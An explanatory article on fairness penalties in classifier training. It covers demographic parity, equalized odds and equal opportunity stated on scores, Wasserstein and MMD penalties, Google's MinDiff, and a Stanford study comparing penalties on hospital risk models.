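# Fairness penalties on model scores: demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity imposed during training

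## Scores, thresholds and the three fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Much of it concerns classifiers, models that learn from past cases to predict a yes/no outcome. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone picks a threshold above which the answer is yes. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness for such systems. One way to push a model towards them is to add a training penalty for differences between groups, alongside the penalty for wrong predictions.

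For example, a bank's lending model takes an applicant's features, such as income and payment history, and returns a score f, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The true outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The sensitive attribute A, here 0 or 1, records the applicant's group, such as their sex or race, and the bank wants to be fair across these groups. The bank chooses a threshold t and lends to everyone who scores above it. Suppose that 100 people apply from each group, and that 80 in group 0 and 50 in group 1 would repay.

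### The criteria for yes/no decisions

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in both groups, regardless of how many people in each group repay. If the groups are the same size and the bank lends to 60 people in group 0, it must lend to 60 in group 1.

*Equalized odds* compares only people with the same outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as independence between the decision and the sensitive attribute, given the outcome Y. For yes/no outcomes, the groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get a loan) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one). Say the bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. It lends to 72 + 4 = 76 of the 100 people in group 0 and 45 + 10 = 55 of the 100 in group 1. Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity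 fails because the approval rates differ by 21 percentage points.

*Equal opportunity*, from the same paper, keeps only the condition on repayers. The bank could approve 20% of defaulters in one group and 40% in the other and still satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues meant the condition to apply to the class with the advantageous outcome, here the people who deserve the loan. Other papers apply it to the negatives, which makes sense where the harm is a wrongful accusation, so it is worth checking which class a paper means.

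Following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in group 0 and carelessly in group 1, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally when the bank has little data on group 1. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, so lending to exactly the 80 and the 50 who would repay would violate it. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) consider parity of outcomes particularly suitable when the historical decisions in the training data are biased against a group, but possibly misleading when the data hold trustworthy outcomes.

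So the choice depends largely on how far one trusts Y. In lending there is good reason to doubt it, because a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) describe a bank that has refused credit to minority applicants without assessing them and so has few records of them. They note that such a bias is hard to detect from the training data alone.

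All three criteria are also limited because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics, which no test of this kind can tell apart, although many people would judge them differently. In one, the most accurate score uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly determines repayment and is correlated with group membership.

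### From decisions to scores

Decision thresholds can change over time. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of college admissions, where the numbers of places and applicants change from year to year. A bank might raise its threshold when money is tight. A model that satisfies demographic parity at a threshold of 0.5 does not necessarily satisfy it at 0.6.

To avoid dependence on a threshold, each criterion can be stated on the score f itself. Demographic parity becomes f ⟂ A, meaning that scores are independent of the sensitive attribute A. Equalized odds becomes f ⟂ A | Y, where Y is the outcome, and equal opportunity requires the same independence within only one outcome class. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, call these versions threshold-free. Other authors use "strong"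 or "threshold invariant" fairness to mean much the same thing.

The score version implies the decision version because a group's approval rate at threshold t is the share of its scores above t. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, those shares are equal at every t. Conversely, if the shares are equal at every t, the two distributions must be the same. Repeating the argument separately for repayers and defaulters gives the result for equalized odds. Both groups must have the same threshold, however. With a cutoff of 0.5 for one group and 0.6 for the other, equal score distributions will generally produce unequal approval rates.

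Approximately equal score distributions also limit the approval gap. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, showed that if the two score densities never differ by more than ε, the gap at threshold t is at most ε times the smaller of t and 1 − t, so it never exceeds ε/2.

Equalized odds has a well-known graphical form. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. At a threshold of 1 the bank approves nobody, so the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the bank approves more repayers and more defaulters, until it approves everyone at (1, 1). Hardt and colleagues draw one curve for each group. At each threshold t, the horizontal coordinate is the share of that group's defaulters who score above t, and the vertical coordinate is the share of its repayers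 who do. Over all values of t, these coordinates give the complete score distributions of defaulters and repayers, so threshold-free equalized odds holds if and only if the groups' points coincide at every t.

A score satisfies equalized odds only if the groups have equal true and false positive rates at every threshold t, so comparing their ROC curves, or the areas under them, cannot establish it. Suppose each score in group 1 is exactly 0.1 lower than its counterpart in group 0. The two curves look the same because an ROC plot does not show the thresholds, but at t = 0.5 the groups are at different points along the curve. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and reserve "identical" for curves that agree at every threshold.

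### An example with four scores

For example, a bank might score two applicants from each of two groups, giving 0.4 and 0.6 in group 0 and 0.1 and 0.9 in group 1. Both groups average 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves one applicant from each group, so the approval rates are equal. At a threshold of 0.7, it approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1.

| Threshold between | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Gap |
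|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is 0.5 on two threshold intervals, each 0.3 long, and zero elsewhere. Its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.

The same number comes out of a quite different calculation. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Here the cheapest plan moves 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.9. Each move carries half the earth over a distance of 0.3, for a total of 0.3. (Pairing 0.4 with 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.1 would cost 0.5.)

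Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that, for scores between 0 and 1, the gap between two groups' selection rates, averaged over all thresholds, equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between their score distributions. Both are the area between the groups' cumulative curves, the first computed threshold by threshold and the second rank by rank. The distance is also the smallest expected share of decisions that change when one group's scores are moved to match the other's and the threshold is chosen uniformly at random. For example, moving a score from 0.4 to 0.1 changes the applicant's decision only if the threshold lies between those values, which is true of 30% of possible thresholds.

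The difference in mean scores is a much weaker measure. Han and colleagues proved that it never exceeds the threshold-averaged gap, and in the four-score case it is 0 while the threshold-averaged gap is 0.3. When they trained a model on US census data about employment with the difference in means as a penalty, the average scores of men and women were almost equal, but the two distributions still differed visibly.

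Equalizing selection rates at one threshold can widen the gaps between groups at others. Jiang and colleagues took a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will sign up for a term deposit and shifted each age group's scores by a constant chosen to equalize selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. The gap at 0.5, summed over groups, fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the threshold-averaged gap, summed over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.057. Training with a Wasserstein penalty instead reduced the averaged gap to 0.050. Shifting scores to equalize selection at one threshold also widened the averaged gap on the Adult income dataset, but narrowed it on datasets of German credit and community crime rates.

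### The penalized objective

Training normally means searching for the model parameters that make the average prediction loss as small as possible. A fairness penalty adds a term to that search:

minimize: average prediction loss + λ × R

R is a number that is zero when the chosen criterion holds and grows as the gap between groups widens, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developer sets. An *unconditional* penalty computes R over all applicants and so targets demographic parity. A *conditional* penalty compares repayers across groups, defaulters across groups, or both, and targets equal opportunity or equalized odds.

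The effect of R depends heavily on how it compares the groups. On the four scores above, a penalty on the difference in means is zero, so it does not push the scores to change. A Wasserstein penalty starts at 0.3 and pulls 0.1 towards 0.4 and 0.9 towards 0.6. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another common choice, uses pairwise similarities between scores and can detect differences beyond the mean.

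With λ at zero the model trains as usual. As λ grows, the model gives up accuracy for a smaller R. If λ is large enough, training ends in a trivial solution where everyone gets the same score, which satisfies all three criteria perfectly. Something similar probably happened in one of the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. On the German credit data, three fair-training methods all had a gap of exactly zero at threshold 0.5 and the same error rate, 30.6%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports 70% accuracy for nearly constant classifiers on that dataset, so the three methods had most likely put every applicant on the same side of the threshold. A small gap therefore means little until one has checked that the model still distinguishes between applicants.

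Computing the penalty requires each person's group during training, but the finished model need not take the group as an input. Zafar and colleagues stress this because anti-discrimination law in many countries restricts the use of protected attributes in decisions.

A hard constraint instead requires minimizing the loss while keeping R below a stated limit. When the loss and the constraint are both convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), the right λ leads to the same solution, and Zafar and colleagues note that their constrained problem can be rewritten as a penalized one. This equivalence is rarely guaranteed for neural networks. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed λ sets the rate at which accuracy is traded against the requirement, and that nobody knows in advance what level of R will result.

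Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The smaller weights left the average at 54% or below and the larger ones raised it to 75% or more, so none hit the target. They then let the weight adjust during training, so that it rose while the constraint was violated and fell once there was slack. This hit the target for 15 of 20 settings of the adjustment speed, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the result is mainly about the effort of tuning.

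Their other objection, perhaps the stronger one for fairness, concerns accountability. Lowering λ relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see that a stated limit has been raised. They accept that penalties suit preferences one is willing to trade off. They also accept that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data, but see no reason to expect a penalty to do better.

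Post-processing changes the outputs or thresholds after training. For example, the bank can give each group its own cutoff, but it must then know each applicant's group when it decides.

### Origins

The fairness penalty goes back at least to 2012, when Kamishima and colleagues added one to logistic regression. Their term measured the mutual information between the predicted class and the sensitive feature, or how much one reveals about the other. They were responding to evidence that hiding the feature from a model does not eliminate disparities in its predictions. In income data that Calders and Verwer had studied, the share of men with high incomes was 19 percentage points higher than the share of women. A simple classifier widened the gap to 34 points, and removing sex from its inputs reduced it only to 28, because other features were correlated with sex.

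In 2015, Zafar and colleagues constrained the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary. They used this as a tractable proxy for the "80% rule" in US employment regulation, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. With two groups, zero covariance means equal average distances, so selection rates can still differ, as in the four-score example. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria based on error rates, equalized odds and equal opportunity, along with a post-processing method to achieve them. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar idea, called disparate mistreatment, during training by constraining misclassification rates.

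Jiang and colleagues (2019) and Chen and Wu (2020) then worked on whole score distributions. In *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes*, Sohn, Song and Lin (2024) extended the score versions of demographic parity and equalized odds to sensitive attributes that are continuous, such as age in years, or a mixture of types.

Parity at every threshold is not always desirable, however. Matching whole distributions also constrains regions of the score where no decision will ever fall, which may reduce accuracy with no benefit. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity only above a chosen cutoff, and its example is a hospital that uses a model to pick out high-risk patients for intensive monitoring. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) includes a version that imposes parity at a finite list of thresholds.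 The penalty in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* depends on a single threshold, which the developer must fix before training using a cost calculation, a regulation or validation data. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) still penalizes differences in group mean scores because means are easy to optimize, but it warns that equal means do not imply equal decision rates. For the four applicants above, demographic parity holds at a threshold of 0.5, so a bank has a problem only if it expects to move its threshold.

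## Google's MinDiff penalty: matching scores across groups

MinDiff is a fairness penalty that researchers at Google developed for classifiers that enforce the company's content rules. Such a classifier might score a comment on how likely it is to break the rules, and the service removes comments that score above a threshold. A high score is bad for the user, unlike in the lending example, and the most worrying error is a false positive, where the service removes a harmless comment. MinDiff compares the groups' scores only among harmless items (the negatives), so it is a conditional penalty that targets equal opportunity for the negative class.

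### The correlation penalty

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) described the first version, built for an unnamed Google product. Human raters judged a sample of items against the product's policy, and a model learned to predict the average rating, a number between 0 and 1. The service acted against every item whose predicted rating exceeded a threshold. The original linear model wrongly flagged items from one group of users, here called G, at 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. For another group, H, the ratio was 2.18.

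The team first tried adversarial training. An extra part of the network learns to predict the user's group from the model's internal layer, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. This narrowed the gap, but training was sometimes unstable. They then turned to a simpler objective:

minimize: prediction loss + λ × |correlation between f and A among the negatives|

The prediction loss still covers every item. The second term, which doesn't require training a second network, covers only items whose average human rating falls below the threshold, because only those can become false positives. Since A is 0 or 1, the correlation equals the difference between the groups' mean scores, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by the standard deviation of the scores, where p is the share of items with A = 1.

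Beutel and colleagues also argued that raw false positive rates can be misleading. In their data, one group had relatively more harmless items close to the policy line, where human raters were uncertain. When they compared false positive rates among items with similar average ratings, they found that differences in difficulty explained only part of the gap. The penalty pulls together the scores of all negatives without adjusting for difficulty.

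Most of the improvement for G came from a larger model. Replacing the linear model with a one-hidden-layer network cut G's ratio from 2.62 to 1.44. The starting ratio is lower than 5.3, probably because it comes from the comparison that accounts for difficulty. Adversarial training then reduced G's ratio to 1.04, and the correlation penalty reduced it to 1.05 with more stable training. With a separate penalty for each group, H's ratio fell to 1.11, but the model did not flag a smaller share of H's harmless items than before. The ratio must have improved because the model flagged more harmless items from everyone else.

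### Zero correlation without independence

Beutel and colleagues acknowledged that minimizing the correlation does not provably minimize the fairness gap. For example, suppose the four scores from the lending example belong to harmless comments instead, with 0.4 and 0.6 in group 0 and 0.1 and 0.9 in group 1. The means are equal, so the correlation and the penalty are both zero, but the removal rates still differ at many thresholds.

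In a later account of the method, *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) wrote that the correlation penalty essentially equalizes the average and the variance of the scores. With two groups, however, the correlation is zero whenever the averages are equal, as in the example, where the variances are 0.01 and 0.16. Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem, because a model can lower the correlation by spreading out the scores within each group without changing the difference in means.

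Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found a similar weakness in constraints on the groups' mean outputs. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult census data, varying the strictness of the constraint and the complexity of the classifier. For complex classifiers, tightening the constraint had no effect on the gap in decisions between groups. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing its outputs for a few selected people, which moves the mean but leaves nearly all decisions unchanged. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 leaves less room for this but does not rule it out.

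### Maximum mean discrepancy

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) named MinDiff in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. They replaced the correlation in the objective with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and kept the rest. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008) had developed MMD in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

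MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce when applied to the scores. If the only function is the score itself, MMD is the difference in means. A family of smooth curves can also detect other differences between the groups' scores. For the four comments, a curve that is high in the middle of the range and low at both ends gives group 0 a clearly higher average than group 1.

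Searching through a whole family of functions sounds expensive, but for some families the answer reduces to averages of pairwise similarities. A function called a kernel supplies the similarities. The Gaussian kernel that Prost and colleagues used is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²)

where x and y are two scores and l is the kernel length. Two equal scores have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. The penalty combines three averages:

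squared MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

Prost and colleagues write this quantity as MMD, but in Gretton and colleagues' notation it is MMD². If the two groups have the same scores, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Each average within a group includes every score paired with itself. With a kernel length of 0.5, the four comments give the following values.

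| Pairs | Distances | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within group 0 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1, 0.852, 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Within group 1 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0.077, 0.077 | 0.539 |
| Between the groups | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.698, 0.698, 0.368, 0.368 | 0.533 |

The squared MMD is 0.926 + 0.539 − 2 × 0.533, or about 0.40, for two groups whose correlation penalty is zero.

The result depends on the kernel. Gretton and colleagues proved that if the kernel is "universal", MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is universal, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance between scores without squaring it. Simpler kernels are not universal. *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021) explains that a linear kernel distinguishes distributions only by their means, and a second-order polynomial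 kernel only by their means and variances. With a linear kernel, the squared MMD of the four comments would again be zero.

### The gradient and the kernel length

A network learns by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A false positive rate gives no usable gradient because it jumps when a score crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) varies smoothly with every score, so it does give a usable gradient.

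In the example with a kernel length of 0.5, the penalty pulls group 1's scores of 0.1 and 0.9 towards the middle, because moving either score inwards lowers the squared MMD at a rate of 1.33 per unit. It pushes group 0's scores of 0.4 and 0.6 outwards, at a rate of 0.78 each. Training multiplies these rates by λ, adds them to those from the prediction loss and backpropagates the sums to the network's weights.

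The kernel length controls how far apart two scores can be and still count as similar. For the four comments, the squared MMD is 1.01 at a length of 0.1, 0.40 at 0.5, 0.05 at 1 and 0.0001 at 5. When the length is large compared with the distances between scores, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is almost a comparison of means, which are equal here.

A short length produces a large penalty but not necessarily a useful gradient. With a length of 0.1, the gradient on the score of 0.1 is about 350 times weaker than with a length of 0.5, because no score in group 0 is close enough to affect it much. This weakening should be much milder in a real batch, where hundreds of scores fill the gaps.

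Prost and colleagues tested different kernel lengths on the Adult data, using penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy decreased slightly as the length fell from 10 to 0.1, and dropped below 0.1. The gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate lengths. They found a good compromise between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's scores, and suggested the standard deviation as a rule of thumb for other data. They presented this as a hypothesis because they had examined only one dataset.

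### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Networks usually train on small random samples, called mini-batches, and update their weights after each one. Beutel and colleagues computed the correlation on a mini-batch of negatives, and the same approach works for MMD. It also reduces computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of scores. A batch of 256 has about 65,000 pairs, while a dataset of 40,000 has 1.6 billion. Gretton and colleagues also offer an approximation whose computing time grows only linearly, but it uses the data less efficiently.

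Estimates of squared MMD from small batches are too high on average because the formula also compares each score with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. Even if the two groups have the same score distribution, the expected estimate is (1/m + 1/n) × (1 − K), where m and n are the numbers of people from each group in the batch and K is the average similarity between two different people's scores. If K is 0.5, this is 0.10 with ten people per group and 0.01 with a hundred.

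The excess also distorts training. The model can reduce it only by raising K, which means squeezing everyone's scores together, and that lowers accuracy without making the model fairer. Gretton and colleagues give an unbiased estimate that leaves out the self-pairs, but Prost and colleagues adopted a formula that includes them, so it helps to have many people from both groups in each batch.

### The census experiment

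Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties on the Adult dataset, which has census records for over 40,000 people. The task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and batches of 256 people. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate, and the false positive rates of men and women differed by 12 percentage points.

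They then trained the network with the correlation penalty and with MMD, using either a Gaussian or a Laplace kernel of length 0.1. For each penalty they tried a range of weights and averaged 20 training runs at each weight. At small weights, correlation and MMD performed about equally well. At larger weights MMD did better, bringing the gap below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never brought the gap below 0.02. The choice of kernel made little difference.

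At its largest weights, the correlation penalty reduced accuracy to about 65%, well below the 76% or so that a model would reach by always predicting the lower bracket. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and a constant prediction leaves no gap between groups. The correlation penalty may not lead the model to this solution because the correlation stays the same when all the scores shrink towards a common value. MMD kept most of the model's advantage over the constant prediction. The unpenalized model beat it by about 8.5 points, and the model with the MMD penalty beat it by about 7.

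The MMD penalty does not depend on a threshold, but Prost and colleagues measured fairness only as a difference in error rates at one threshold. Matching the distributions narrowed the gap there, but they did not measure it at other thresholds. Averaging the gap over thresholds, as Jiang and colleagues did, would have tested the method's main advantage directly. Prost and colleagues also tested only one dataset, one sensitive attribute and one small network.

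### Two production systems

Prost and colleagues also tested MMD on two Google systems. The first was a classifier that flags undesirable items, with a threshold chosen to catch a fixed share of them. The false positive rate for the protected group was 5.22 times the majority group's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Neither penalty harmed performance on the main task. Prost and colleagues gave no ratio for the system without a penalty, so it is unclear how much the correlation penalty helped.

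MMD was clearly better than correlation here, but the classifier was still almost three times as likely to flag a harmless item from the protected group. A penalty on whole distributions may be poorly suited to correcting a large ratio between two small rates. Suppose a model flags 1% of harmless items in one group and 3% in the other, and the score distributions otherwise match. The ratio is 3, but the distributions differ in only 2% of their mass, so the squared MMD is at most 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008. The penalty would need a very large weight to correct a difference that small.

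The second system was a recommender, which predicts whether a user will click on an item and ranks items accordingly. Its fairness measure and penalty came from *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The measure uses pairs of items of which the user clicked exactly one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model ranked the clicked item higher, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between pairs whose clicked item belongs to a subgroup and pairs whose clicked item does not. Prost and colleagues computed the gap separately for different levels of user satisfaction after the click and added up the results.

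The penalty discourages dependence between two items' difference in score and their difference in group label, each calculated as the clicked item's value minus the other's. The correlation version reduced the total gap by 60%, and MMD reduced the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original. In online experiments, the changes had a neutral effect on the system's overall performance.

### Training with few group labels

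MinDiff suits services that know the group of only some of their users. Prost and Beutel explain that Google often gets demographic data from users who volunteer it, and that some users decline or later delete it. Privacy policies can also rule out the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which requires a separate threshold for each group. MinDiff computes the prediction loss on all the training data and the penalty only on items with known groups, and the finished model doesn't need group labels.

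However, the penalty equalizes scores among people who have shared their demographics, and these people may differ from those who have not. Later experiments also found that MinDiff overfits when group labels are scarce and can fail in networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

### The TensorFlow library

In November 2020 Google released MinDiff as part of Model Remediation, an add-on to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software. Prost and Beutel reported that Google had by then launched improvements to several classifiers that moderate content quality. They preferred the penalty to adversarial training because adversarial training had too often caused models to degenerate, which made product teams wary.

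Misherghi and Greenspan (2020), in *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, demonstrated the library on a classifier of toxic online comments. The baseline model wrongly flagged comments mentioning some religions more often than comments mentioning others. To apply the penalty, a developer supplies three data streams: the ordinary training set, harmless comments that mention the disadvantaged groups, and harmless comments that mention the majority group. The prediction loss uses the ordinary training set and the penalty compares the other two streams, so even a rare group appears at every training step. Misherghi and Greenspan had seen MinDiff work well with at least 5,000 examples in each comparison stream.

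In the demonstration, the disadvantaged groups were comments mentioning Jews or Muslims, and the majority group was comments mentioning Christians. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the difference in false positive rates between the worst-off group and the majority fell from 0.024 to 0.006. After training, Misherghi and Greenspan lowered the threshold from 0.45 to 0.40 to keep the new model's overall false positive rate similar to the old one's. It helped that the penalty did not depend on a threshold, since a penalty tied to 0.45 would have targeted the wrong point. They presented this as an untuned demonstration of the software, so it is weak evidence about how well the method works in general.

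The library's default kernel length is 0.1, and TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.GaussianKernel* page gives the standard deviation of the predictions as a good first guess. Developers can compare either probabilities or the raw outputs used to calculate them, and TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.MMDLoss* page suggests probabilities for classifiers. The variant on TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.AdjustedMMDLoss* page divides the penalty by the sum of the variances of the two groups' mean predictions.

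Google no longer develops the library. Its last release was in May 2022, according to the *tensorflow-model-remediation* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages. The last change in its GitHub repository (TensorFlow, 2020) was in March 2023. TensorFlow had archived the repository by August 2025, making it read-only, but the documentation was still online in 2026.

Researchers continue to use the method without the library. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes an MMD penalty among its four widely used baselines, and *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) includes its own implementation of MinDiff, with a different term for each fairness criterion. For demographic parity, that implementation compares the groups' scores over all cases, and for equal opportunity it can compare the positives alone. With more than two groups, it averages the distance between each group's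 distribution and the distribution for everyone. The penalty weight needs tuning, and the experiments covered 17 values from 0 to 10.

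## The Stanford hospital study: unconditional and conditional penalties compared

MinDiff compares the groups' scores only among harmless items. A developer could instead compare them over everyone, or separately within each outcome class. Pfohl and colleagues at Stanford University tested these options on hospital records, using models that estimated a patient's risk of events such as dying in hospital. Each penalty pushed a model towards demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. Equal opportunity here concerns the positives, the patients who had the event.

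### Three penalties in two forms

Each penalty adds up the differences between each group's scores and those of the whole population. In the table, Fₖ is the distribution of scores in group k and F is the distribution for all patients. A superscript 1 restricts a distribution to patients who had the event, and a superscript 0 to those who did not. The letter m is the mean score of the corresponding patients.

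| Penalty | Criterion | MMD form | Squared-mean form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Demographic parity | Σₖ MMD(Fₖ, F) | Σₖ (mₖ − m)² |
| Positive conditional | Equal opportunity | Σₖ MMD(Fₖ¹, F¹) | Σₖ (mₖ¹ − m¹)² |
| Conditional | Equalized odds | Σₖ MMD(Fₖ¹, F¹) + Σₖ MMD(Fₖ⁰, F⁰) | Σₖ (mₖ¹ − m¹)² + Σₖ (mₖ⁰ − m⁰)² |

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a Gaussian kernel, as in MinDiff.

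Pfohl and colleagues computed the penalties on log f instead of f during training. On a log scale, the step from a 1% risk to a 2% risk is as large as the step from 10% to 20%, which probably suits rare events such as death, where most scores are small. Taking logs also changes which differences between groups the squared-mean penalty detects. In the lending example, one group's scores of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same mean as the other's 0.1 and 0.9, but their logs average −0.71 and −1.20, so the penalty is no longer zero.

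Comparing each group with the whole population makes large groups look closer to parity, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. A group's gap from the population equals its gap from everyone else multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the group's share of all patients. In the Stanford data, White patients were 54% of the total and Black patients 4%, so the gap from the population is 46% of the gap from everyone else for White patients and 96% for Black patients.

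### Unequal base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients, and 60 patients in group 0 and 30 in group 1 will be readmitted. A perfect predictor scores those 90 patients 1 and everyone else 0. The mean scores equal the base rates, 0.6 and 0.3, and the overall mean is 0.45, so the unconditional squared-mean penalty on the plain scores is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. The conditional penalty is zero because all readmitted patients score 1 and all others score 0, whatever their group.

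With yes/no predictions, the model avoids the unconditional penalty only if it flags the same number of patients in each group. If it flags 45 in each, it misses 15 patients in group 0 and wrongly flags 15 in group 1. Any number from 30 to 60 produces 30 errors among the 200 patients, and any number outside that range produces more.

This makes the conditional penalty look better, but no hospital model predicts readmission perfectly. So a patient from the group with the higher base rate will often get a higher risk estimate than a similar patient from the other group. Readmitted patients in the two groups then have different scores, and the conditional penalty pulls the model away from its best estimates. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined six causal structures that could generate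 such data. If a model can use the group as an input, as the Stanford models could, the best possible score is not guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds under any of the six.

Asking for demographic parity and equalized odds together is worse still. Let s₁(t) be the share of readmitted patients who score above a threshold t, and s₀(t) the share of other patients who do. Under equalized odds, both shares are the same in the two groups. A group with base rate p therefore has p × s₁(t) + (1 − p) × s₀(t) of its members above the threshold. Demographic parity requires this to be equal for base rates p₀ and p₁, and subtracting one side from the other gives

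(p₀ − p₁) × (s₁(t) − s₀(t)) = 0

If the base rates differ, s₁(t) must equal s₀(t) at every threshold. Readmitted patients then have the same score distribution as everyone else, so the score carries no information about readmission.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same result with kernel methods and extend it to approximate fairness. For yes/no decisions, the gap in selection rates between groups plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. If the base rates are 60% and 30%, and a model's true positive rate is 60 points above its false positive rate, the sum is at least 18 points.

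Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example with 8,000 mortgage applications, in which 10% of younger applicants and 33% of more experienced workers would repay. The bank satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds by preselecting 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, which a lottery could also do. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, note that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it needs no outcome labels. They recommend checking the base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

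### The experiments

Pfohl and colleagues used three databases, which gave them 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARR, from Stanford's hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| Optum CDM, US insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
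| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Intensive-care stay over 3 days; over 7 days; death in intensive care; death in hospital | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

The models were neural networks. Their inputs, about 540,000 for Stanford, were mostly yes/no facts about a patient's history, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The inputs also included race, sex and age.

For each database, the team set aside a random 10% of patients as a test set. For the Stanford and Boston data, they divided the remaining patients into ten parts and trained ten models, each using a different part for validation. The insurance data were too large for this, so they used a single split.

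The researchers first chose the network's size and learning rate by trying 50 random configurations without any penalty. They then trained the best configuration with each of the six penalties at ten values of λ, spaced evenly on a log scale from 0.001 to 10. Across all the problems, this makes 1,500 combinations of problem, penalty and weight. Reusing the unpenalized model's settings saved computation, but it may have made the penalties appear to reduce performance more than necessary.

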